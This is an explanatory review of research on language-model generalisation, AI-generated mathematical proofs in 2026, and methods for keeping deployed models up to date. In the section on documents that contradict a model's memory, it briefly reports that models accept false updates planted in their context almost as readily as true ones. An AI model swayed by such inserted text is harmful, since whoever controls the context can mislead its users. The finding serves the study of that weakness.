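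The gap shows that GPT-4 relied heavily on practice with base 10, just as it relied on practice with common shifts in the cipher experiments. But GPT-4 still scored far above guessing in base 9, so the gap doesn't show that it had no general method. Most adults would also make more mistakes in base 9. Training for reasoning greatly reduced this kind of gap in the cipher experiments, so the 2023 result is a poor guide to current models.

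*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) reports a newer, more abstract test of whether models can give up a default answer. A model sees a table that links inputs to outputs and has to invent a missing middle step. The obvious solution is to make the middle step a copy of the inputs or the outputs, but added conditions rule out both.

The smallest puzzle has one input, one output, and a middle step of at most three elements. It also requires an operation that moves some of these elements, returns them to their places when applied a second time, and leaves the element that the input leads to where it is. The default answer, a single element, fails because nothing could move. Two elements have to swap while a third stays in place, so the answer must have exactly three.

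Three commercial models gave a default answer in 106 of 108 trials without the conditions and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all 14 models, only one of 13,300 attempts under the conditions produced a default answer, although some models made other mistakes. These results apply directly to deployed models, and the models are unlikely to have memorized the solutions because a computer generated the puzzles. However, the prompt states every condition, so the test measures how well a model follows unusual rules and not whether it would think of them.

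### New combinations in small models

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, took the other approach and trained small models from scratch on a made-up task. "Chain of thought" is the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. Here it consisted of applying two operations in turn to a short string of letters:

- Operation A moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR.
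- Operation B moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

The models got everything right on pairs of operations they were trained on. The researchers then tested them on pairs left out of the training data.

| Pairs in training | Pair in test | Reasoning correct | Answer correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA, AB, BA | BB | 100% | 0.01% |
| AB, BA, BB | AA | 100% | 0.01% |
| AB | BA | 0% | 100% |
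| BA | AB | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the models carried out the steps in the order they had learned but still reached the right answer, because A and B give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns and that apparent reasoning can be a "brittle mirage".

The models clearly didn't learn the intended rule, but their training examples hardly required it. In the first row, whenever B came first in training, A came second. A model could learn to do A after B without using the second instruction and still make no mistakes in training. On BB, it would get the first step right but the answer wrong, as these models did. The second row has the same flaw with A and B swapped. This shortcut would stop working if training included many more operations and combinations.

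Zhao and colleagues also report 0% in harder conditions where the models were trained only on AA and then had to use B. This result was inevitable because nothing in their training showed what B does.

Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to make the length four. Small changes to the prompt also lowered accuracy, especially inserting a token. But the models recovered quickly with further training. They could handle an unseen combination after training on data that included only about 0.015% new examples, which suggests that they had already learned most of what they needed.

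The researchers support their view with a theorem. If the loss on any example is between 0 and B, then with high probability

$$\text{test loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + 2B\,\Delta + \text{a small term},$$

where Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of examples. When the test uses only combinations that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. The loss can never be more than B anyway, so the theorem says nothing about these tests. This measure of distance has the same weakness as support, because it ignores similarity. A problem with one word changed counts as being as far from the training data as a problem in another language.

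The study is better evidence about what happens when a company fine-tunes a model on too few kinds of example than about deployed models in general. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and their size made little difference. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends after fine-tuning Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Qwen3 (14 billion) on the same task, but narrow fine-tuning can itself create a rigid habit. A user of a commercial model would explain both operations in plain words, to a model that has already followed many other instructions.

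### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan's team in which a model predicted orbits without finding a single law of gravity. The team trained a network with 109 million weights on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. In new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

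The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, this force depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The network's predictions were poor, though a network that had already learned this law from the orbits should have needed few examples. When a program searched for the formula that best described the predictions, it found a different nonsensical formula for each sample of systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, the researchers gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions.

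Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up their network. Vafa's team had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network started with no information about which intervals were neighbours and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Their network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done before Newton.

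To get from ellipses to forces, they also limited how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

$$x_{\text{next}} \approx 2x_{\text{now}} - x_{\text{previous}} + a\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. With a long record of positions, a network can draw the ellipse and continue it. With only the most recent ones, it has to work out the acceleration, and this network did develop an internal representation of the force.

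So the failure wasn't a general limit of this type of network. But the researchers hid the older positions because they knew that Newton's laws don't need them, and someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't know which positions it needs. Without the restriction, the task doesn't favour forces over ellipses, since both predict the orbits equally well.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test with three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems, along with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without mentioning that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law of gravitation surely appeared many times in the models' training data. Because the masses don't change within a system, a model that applied the law could have found the one unknown constant from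 a single known force and calculated the rest.

This small test is more informative about deployed models than the main experiment is. It suggests that a 2025 model could know a law but not recognize that a problem required it. Arithmetic errors may explain part of the failure, since each answer required 450 numbers. Repeating the test with the word "force" added to the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

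### Research problems without their solutions

*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on research problems taken from 1,214 papers accepted at the 2025 ICLR, a major AI conference. A language model rewrote each abstract as a problem statement that left out the solution. Other models then had to propose a method without searching the web, and could revise it in response to a model's criticism.

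The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, produced a feasible and complete proposal for 70% to 74% of the problems, according to an AI judge. Its proposal matched the published solution for only 17% to 19%. One of the matched problems was how to store hierarchical data. Two models independently proposed the paper's solution, which was to extend a known type of memory network to hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits such data.

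Mishra and colleagues interpret the high success rate and the low match rate as problem-solving rather than recall. But a proposal can differ from the published one and still come from the training data. In another example, the published method borrowed from models of the brain, while the language models suggested established statistical techniques, and these proposals counted as different. An earlier abstract for *AInstein* had presented rediscovery as the goal, with famous discoveries turned into puzzles without the usual technical terms. If either a high or a low match rate would count as a success, the match rate can't be used to distinguish reasoning from recall.

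The judge is another weak point, because GPT-OSS-120B was grading its own proposals. With a Qwen model as judge, the success rate was even higher, at 84%. The study with human experts is better evidence. Twenty AI researchers compared proposals with published solutions, without knowing which was which, on problems from the 2026 conference that came after the models' cutoffs. Leaving out ties, they preferred the models' proposals 73.5% of the time for solving the problem and 65.2% for originality, with no clear difference in feasibility. However, the researchers often disagreed with one another. Nobody had tested the models' proposals either, so these only had to look good on paper, which gave them an advantage over published methods that had to work in experiments.

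The models seemed weakest when a solution depended on an analogy with another field. One paper sped up AI agents with an idea from computer processors, which predict upcoming work and start it early. The models instead suggested storing earlier results and using faster software. The evidence for this weakness is mostly a few such examples. The study tested large models, but they were well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

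### Can a model think of a new hypothesis?

In all these tests the researchers chose the problem, and often the form of the answer too. Zahavy's argument that language models couldn't have discovered general relativity is about an earlier step, abduction, which means inventing the hypothesis. Zahavy thinks Einstein came up with his hypothesis by imagining what a person in an elevator would feel.

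Zahavy divides Einstein's thought experiment into imagining a situation and then finding an explanation for it. He accepts that the ARC puzzles, where a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, already test the second part. He thinks the physical imagination is missing, and he proposes connecting models to simulated worlds in which they can act.

Critics doubt that a body, or a simulation of one, is necessary. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed units:

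$$E = h\nu,$$

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Planck was working on the mathematics of heat and light, and no bodily sensation suggested the idea. The example works well against the need for a body. It works less well for their further claim that Planck had no data to generalize from. Planck first found a formula that fitted new measurements of the spectrum, and introduced the energy units weeks later to explain why it worked.

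Balani and Panda summarize two other replies. Zheng-Xin notes that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. This wasn't possible in 1915, because quantum field theory didn't exist yet, but it shows that a theory can be reached in more than one way. Farmer argues that some discoveries consist of recognizing that two separately developed ideas are the same, which requires no physical contact with the world. Einstein's insight may be one of these discoveries, since it treats the mass that resists acceleration and the mass that responds to gravity as a single quantity.

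Balani and Panda still think that language models can't make such discoveries, but for a different reason. They argue that a system gives up a false theory only when its errors have physical consequences for it, and that a model with fixed weights faces none. They cite a result in which models' uncertainty about their output hardly changed as accuracy fell from 100% to 17% on harder problems. That is a real weakness, because a model that doesn't detect its failures has little to prompt it to look for another explanation. But a failed test or a contradiction in the context could also signal that a theory is wrong, so the missing signal may not have to be physical.

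Luciano Floridi and colleagues raise another doubt, which Balani and Panda also discuss. Training text is full of explanations people have already worked out, so a model can write something that looks like a hypothesis by imitating them. This is a good reason not to be impressed by an explanation just because it is plausible, but the objection is weaker if the explanation is also new, specific and later confirmed, whatever process produced it.

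Experiments haven't settled the matter. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that most earlier studies found models consistently worse than people at abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that there is still no widely adopted way to define or measure abduction. The studies it covers used models with 3 to 72 billion weights, according to Balani and Panda, so they provide little evidence about the largest models. Many tests also have models choose between ready-made explanations, which is easier than inventing one.

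Shi and colleagues designed their puzzles to test one step in Zahavy's "jump", and the near-perfect scores show that some models can do that step. The researchers acknowledge that Einstein also had to work out which conditions a new theory should satisfy, whereas their prompts supply the conditions. Zahavy limits the argument about physical imagination to the physical sciences, so even a major new mathematical proof by a language model wouldn't refute it.

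## How did models trained on existing text find new mathematics?

Language models found new mathematics largely by combining known methods in long arguments that nobody had put together before. The training that prepared them for this rewards answers that a program can check. In 2026, models proved or disproved dozens of conjectures, nearly all posed by people and some open for generations. Their training text contained many of the methods but not the proofs. A few of the proofs also use objects that appear to be new.

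### A third of the most-discussed problems in six months

The first prominent result came in May, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A rescaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero, whereas the grid's exponent approaches 1 as n grows. OpenAI was testing the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

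OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. On 6 October, the company released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the models about 4,000 problems, so they made publishable progress on roughly 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Of the results, 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

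One of these results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the hypothesis, all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, have real part 1/2. The October paper proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. For primes up to 10²⁴, this limits the error in the standard estimate of their number to roughly 10²¹, while the full hypothesis limits it to roughly 10¹². A proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, credits it to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, also mentions AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which covers a family of similar functions.

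By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were solved in the six months to early December. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, so it favours famous, clearly stated questions.

Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in the October release was similar, at 78 of 372. These counts don't support the idea that the models are mainly good at counterexamples, which might seem to suit them because a computer can try many cases and a single one is enough to refute a general claim.

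### The local smoothing conjecture

When a spherical pulse of sound, one metre in radius and one millimetre thick, moves inwards, it is about 1,000 times as strong by the time it has shrunk to about a millimetre. But it stays that concentrated for only about a thousandth of the time it took to get there. In 1991, Christopher Sogge conjectured that something similar holds for every wave, however it is arranged, and that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so their average strength over time is much lower than their peak.

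To make this exact, let f be the starting shape of a wave in d dimensions, made of ripples with a length of about 1/N, and let u(x,t) be its height at place x and time t. For every p ≥ 2d/(d−1) and every ε > 0, the conjecture says

$$\left(\int_1^2\!\!\int |u(x,t)|^p\,dx\,dt\right)^{1/p} \le\; C\,N^{(d-1)\left(\frac12-\frac1p\right)-\frac1p+\varepsilon}\left(\int |f(x)|^p\,dx\right)^{1/p},$$

where C doesn't depend on N or on the wave. A higher p gives more weight to tall peaks. At a single moment, the exponent can be as large as (d−1)(1/2 − 1/p), and averaging over time saves a further 1/p. For the pulse of sound, with N = 1,000, d = 3 and p = 4, this measure of size grows by a factor of about N^(1/2), or 32, at the moment of focus. Averaged over time, the factor is only about N^(1/4), or 6.

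Mathematicians already knew that proving the conjecture would settle other famous ones, including the Kakeya conjecture. Under the Kakeya conjecture, a set in d dimensions that contains a needle of length 1 pointing in every direction must itself have dimension d, even if its volume is zero. The two conjectures are connected because a wave can be split into narrow beams, each shaped like a needle. If beams in many directions could fit into very little room, the wave would stay tall for longer than the first conjecture allows.

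Before 2026, mathematicians made progress one dimension at a time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* noted that OpenAI's release of 6 October included a proof for four-dimensional Kakeya sets. On 18 October, one of OpenAI's models produced a proof of local smoothing in every dimension, which also gave the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The company had a Lean version of the proof the next day and published both on 26 October.

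According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the key to the proof is a new auxiliary partial differential equation, a second equation set up because its solutions help to control those of the first. Analysts have long used such equations, so this was a new example of a familiar technique. Mathematicians had already established the links from local smoothing to the other conjectures.

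Lean settles whether the proof is correct, provided that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. A person can usually check the statement much faster than the proof. For the October result on the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement is nine lines long and the paper is 199 pages. Understanding why a proof works takes longer. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and it asked outside experts to organize groups to study them.

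### A race that relied on an old technique

The search for elliptic curves of high rank went differently. An equation such as y² = x³ − 2 defines an elliptic curve, and mathematicians look for points on the curve whose coordinates are both fractions. A line through two such points usually meets the curve at a third, so a few points can generate many others. The rank is roughly the number of independent points needed to generate all the points of this kind. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit.

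In 2006, Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve with a rank of at least 28. That record stood for 18 years, until two mathematicians raised it to 29 (Quanta Magazine, *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record*, 2024). In 2026, Claude beat the new record within days (Bischoff, *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*), finding curves with ranks of at least 30 and 31 (Spektrum, *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*). On 17 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted a curve of rank at least 32, found by Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li.

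All three advances of 2026 relied on the technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta's November article *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. AI made the search much faster but did not supply a new search method, and whether rank has an upper limit remained an open question. This is a fair example of AI's limits, but it is only one problem, and the people who worked on it between 2006 and 2024 also kept using the old technique. A contest for the highest rank also rewards finding the next curve more than developing a theory of all curves.

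### Generating and checking

The elliptic curves are a good illustration of why a model can find something that its training text lacks. Finding a curve of rank 32 is very hard, but anyone who is given the curve and 32 points on it can have a computer confirm that the points are independent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen for this property. Nobody knows the solutions, but a program can check any proposed one. The same gap between finding and checking allows a developer to train a model on problems without giving it worked solutions:

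1. The model writes several attempts at each problem in a large collection.
2. A checker marks each attempt, for example by comparing the final number with a known answer, running a program's tests or passing a formal proof to Lean.
3. The training procedure adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts likelier.
4. The improved model tries again, and now succeeds on some problems that it used to fail.

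Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning can make a rare line of reasoning common, because the reward depends only on whether the reasoning worked. Companies publish little about how they trained the models of 2026, but this is the basic method behind reasoning models since o1.

Many attempts can make up for a low success rate. This may have helped talkie, which had 100 tries at each programming problem. The table gives the chances of success for independent attempts.

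| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000001 | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 81% | almost 100% |

The middle column matters for training because a common method compares a small group of attempts at the same problem and learns from the difference between good and bad ones. If all 16 attempts fail, there is no difference to learn from, and at a success rate of 0.001 this happens 98% of the time. Training therefore starts with problems that the model sometimes solves, and as the model improves, it can learn from slightly harder ones.

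Real attempts are not fully independent, and an average success rate can mislead about how many problems repeated attempts will solve. Suppose a model has an average rate of 0.001 over 1,000 problems. If the rate is the same for every problem and attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts at each should solve about 632 of them. But if the model always solves one problem and never solves the others, any number of attempts will solve only one.

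OpenAI produced most of the October results with a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the results cost $100 to $1,000 each on average. Sheer repetition therefore doesn't explain most of them. The model probably did much of the generating and checking within one long piece of reasoning, where it can try an approach, detect that it fails and go back.

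### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or only reliability?

Researchers disagree about what this kind of training does. On one view, it only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for a large k is meant to show which problems the model can solve at all.

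In an invented example, a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 60% | 60% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. The researchers concluded that the training had sharpened existing abilities and narrowed the range of problems that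 the models could solve.

A model can get a high pass@k by luck when the answer is just a number. Answers in the AIME, an American contest that researchers often use for such tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the models' reasoning to rule out luck, and they saw the same pattern in programming tasks, where guessing hardly ever works. Their finding therefore seems sound for the models they tested.

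But the narrowing isn't built into the method. Suppose that training rewards a correct solution with 1 and a wrong one with 0, with β again setting the pull towards the model's original probabilities. The best possible result then multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}.$$

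If training multiplied the odds of a correct solution by 1,000 on every problem, a success rate of 0.001 would become about 0.5, and the success rate wouldn't fall on any problem. Real training does less well because it can reward only the attempts the model happens to make. A rare solution that never comes up during training can lose probability to the ones that do.

*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion after training for longer and on more varied tasks. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for over 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks the original model did worst on. On some mathematics tests where the original model already did well, pass@k for a large k hardly rose or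 fell, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' results.

A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 1%, so failure in every attempt doesn't show that it had no ability. Every text has some probability above zero, by the argument about support, so "new" can't mean that the original probability was zero. The two papers partly disagree about how small a probability has to be before raising it counts as adding an ability.

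This difference matters less than it seems for long proofs. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, or effectively never. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time, even though it could already do every step before the training. In real reasoning the steps aren't independent, and a model can go back and correct a mistake, but small gains in reliability at each step still compound over a long proof.

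Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine what it knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. The model learned to handle new pairs and longer chains than those in this training. Ordinary training on correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. Zhao and colleagues' small models had failed on new pairs, but they learned by imitation and from far fewer operations, so the two results are compatible.

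The results of 2026 make the weakest version of the "only reliability" view hard to defend in practice, since no earlier model could have produced these proofs in a reasonable number of attempts. They don't show which change in the models was responsible, though. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum computing, writes that he tried GPT-5.5 on a favourite open problem with little progress, and learned about a month later that OpenAI had a proof. The more successful model may have differed from GPT-5.5 in its pretraining and computing time as well as its reinforcement learning.

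### Fields without a reliable check

When right answers are rare, a checker is useful only if it almost never accepts wrong ones. If a model makes 1,000 attempts with a success rate of 0.001, about one of them is right. A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of the failures lets through about ten wrong answers, so an accepted answer has only about a 9% chance of being right. Lean avoids this problem because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. Historians, doctors and managers have no comparable checker. Training a model with an unreliable checker is even riskier, because it rewards every answer the checker accepts, including the wrong ones.

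Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. If they are right about the chasm, even many new proofs are weak evidence of how soon models will make comparable progress in law or politics. Many fields lie between these extremes. A chemist can test a proposed compound, but each test takes time and money, so a model can't learn from millions of them as it can from tests of programs.

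The same gap exists within mathematics. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found one of the October papers so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help", with citations that were often irrelevant. A system that checks only correctness does not reward clear writing. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that AI raises productivity by only about 50%, although it often does in minutes what used to take hours, because it is still bad at some parts of the work. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI is superhuman at the subject. Litt doesn't predict this, but the scenario is coherent only because producing results is different from making progress.

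### New results and new concepts

A new result can come entirely from old concepts. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture used infinite class field towers and other tools that specialists in algebraic number theory knew well. Their connection to distances between points in the plane was surprising. The mathematician Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught people something new about the problem and answered with a "moderated yes", because it suggested that number theory is more relevant to such questions than people had suspected.

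Several of the later proofs seem to be of this kind. Yuen's problem concerned how quickly the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once. The AI proof starts where his 2016 paper stopped and adds techniques that he thinks specialists in other fields probably know collectively. Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. He called both solutions deeply creative, and admitted that mathematicians also reuse a few tricks throughout their careers.

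The best candidate for a new concept is in the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. This conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no fast algorithm can approximate the solution even slightly better than a standard method does, unless P = NP. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Moshkovitz, the author's wife, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Earlier work had relied on known ways of encoding information, the long code and the short code, but the AI proof builds a different code by a strange recursive construction. She called it "some alien craziness" and suspected that a proof with a more natural code may also exist.

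This code is better evidence of invention than the unit distance result, since nobody has pointed to an earlier source for it. But the model invented it to solve a problem that Subhash Khot had formulated. The auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof was also invented to solve a problem that a person had formulated. The proposed test with general relativity would require more, because the model would have no ready-made conjecture to prove.

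Braverman argues that there is no "hard" technical signal for which mathematics matters and that the choice belongs to people. This is partly a claim about who should decide, which no AI result could refute. The lack of a signal is also a practical obstacle, because a developer can't easily reward a model for posing a good question when mathematicians may need decades to find out whether it was one. The new code will also take time to judge. A construction that solves one problem becomes a concept in the usual sense when people understand it and use it for other problems, and the day after its release Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs.

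## Can a deployed model be brought up to date without training a new one?

Developers can keep a deployed model current on many facts without training a new one, mainly by letting it search for recent documents. Search often fails when nothing in the user's question suggests that something has changed. Fine-tuning can make a model answer with the newest facts it has already learned. Editing can replace single facts, though large batches of edits can ruin a model's other abilities. Further pretraining on recent text updates much more, but it takes far more compute and can make the model lose what it learned from older text.

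### Four steps to a current answer

Retrieval puts documents into the model's context and leaves its weights as they are. To correct an outdated fact in this way, a model has to do four things:

1. Notice that the fact may have changed.
2. Write a search query that doesn't assume the old answer.
3. Accept what it finds, even if its training text said otherwise.
4. Use the new fact in its answer.

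If a model succeeds at each of four steps 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes all four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In practice, the same hard questions may cause failures at several steps, which would raise the overall success rate, but never above 90%.

Current models seem to be weakest at noticing when they need to check whether something has changed. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested this in *BlindToChange* with pairs of questions about the same event. When asked about the status of the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, Gemini 3.1 Pro found that it is closed until October 2027. When asked for an itinerary in Normandy, the model recommended the museum without checking.

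Their main test used deaths and departures from office that came after the models' cutoffs. One direct question was whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, was alive. The indirect version was a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book. At high reasoning effort, the eight models answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly in nearly all set-ups. With each company's own search tool, their accuracy on the indirect questions was lower by a median of 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort. For departures from office, the gaps were 15.0 and 18.7 points respectively, perhaps because models expect officeholders to change.

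On the direct questions, where the user takes care of the first step, the models mostly managed the later ones. In most set-ups, more than three quarters of the failures on deaths were cases in which the model never searched for whether the person was still alive. At low effort, GPT-5.4 ran no search on 58.5% of the indirect questions about deaths. At high effort, it searched on 97.5% of them and did better than any other model.

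These gaps are not ordinary error rates, because Phukan and colleagues kept an indirect question only if the model, with search turned off, recommended the dead or departed person every time. This is a sensible way to make sure that correct answers come from searching and not luck, but it selects the questions on which the model's memory is most misleading.

Outdated search queries are easier to fix. According to *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), search agents for legal research tend to favour the law as it stood at their training cutoff. The researchers trained one agent with reinforcement learning that rewarded the outcome and gave no guidance on how to write queries. The agent still learned to include dates, writing 502 and 537 dated queries in two tests, compared with 97 to 227 for other agents built on the same model. Its answers also fitted the relevant dates better, by 58% to 80% on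 the researchers' measure. This is stronger evidence than the query count, which could have risen just because the agent searched more.

The newest document is sometimes the wrong one, as when a court needs the law as it stood when someone signed a contract. *Asking For An Old Friend* asked models about statutes as they were before an amendment, and models with web search did much better on recent questions than on older ones. A search engine bias towards the current version of a statute would explain this, though the paper calls its overall evidence for such a bias mixed. It recommends collections that store every version of a statute with its dates.

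### When documents contradict memory

Models are least likely to accept corrections from documents on the facts that most need updating. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports experiments that gave models documents contradicting what they had learned. Models resisted the documents more on facts that change over time, and this predicted resistance better than how well known the fact was. That is a problem for systems that decide when to search by how obscure a subject is, because the holder of a famous office can change overnight.

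Making models more likely to accept corrections would also make them easier to mislead. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), a model often repeated an outdated fact from its context even though the context also contained the correction. It adopted the correction more readily when the wording named the question that the correction answered. But it adopted false updates with that wording nearly as readily as true ones, so anyone who can insert text into the context can change the answer.

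A model should therefore sometimes trust its memory. Let c be the probability that a fact has changed since the cutoff, r the chance that a document reports a real change, and f the chance that it reports a change that never happened. If the model's memory was right at the cutoff, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{changed}\mid\text{report}) = \frac{c\,r}{c\,r+(1-c)\,f}.$$

Here are two examples with invented numbers, r = 95% and f = 2%:

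| Fact | Chance of a change since the cutoff | After one report of a change | After three independent reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coach of a football club | 30% | 95% | almost 100% |
| Capital of a country | 0.01% | 0.5% | 91% |

One ordinary web page should be enough to change the model's answer about the coach, but not about the capital. Three independent pages should be enough for both. Three copies of the same mistaken article should not be, and copied articles are common on the web. The model's memory can also be more accurate than an old document. For example, outdated BoolQ passages led a newer model to give outdated answers.

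Adding more text doesn't reliably help a model choose between an old and a current version of a fact. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model on 100 questions about facts stored in an AI agent's notes. For 74 of the questions, the notes contained an older statement that contradicted the current one, and the model always had both in its context. When the researchers increased the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, the model lost 10 correct answers on these questions and 3 on the other 26. They conclude that competing versions make a model more vulnerable to extra text. But the losses are similar shares of the two groups (14% and 12%), so the extra text may have distracted the model whether or not the facts conflicted.

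### Recognizing outdated answers from inside the model

If a model's computations showed which answers had gone out of date, software could use them to decide when to search. The model's confidence is a poor guide, because a model may be confident in an old answer that it has read thousands of times. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for a better signal in the values a network computes as it answers. They wrote 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company in a given year, and labelled each fact by whether it had changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the internal values, to predict the label.

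The measure is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed fact than to an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe reached 0.80 to 0.93 in six models on facts left out of its training. Existing methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.56.

No model can know about an event that came after its training data, so the probe must be reading something like an expectation of change. Elbadry and colleagues checked whether it had only learned which posts change hands often. If a post changed hands ρ times a year before the cutoff, a simple estimate of the chance that it has changed again t years later is

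$$1-e^{-\rho t}.$$

This estimate scored 0.71, and the probe scored 0.91 on the same questions. The probe still scored 0.78 on facts with no recorded change before the cutoff. However, it could be using ordinary clues that the formula does not include, such as when someone's term was due to end.
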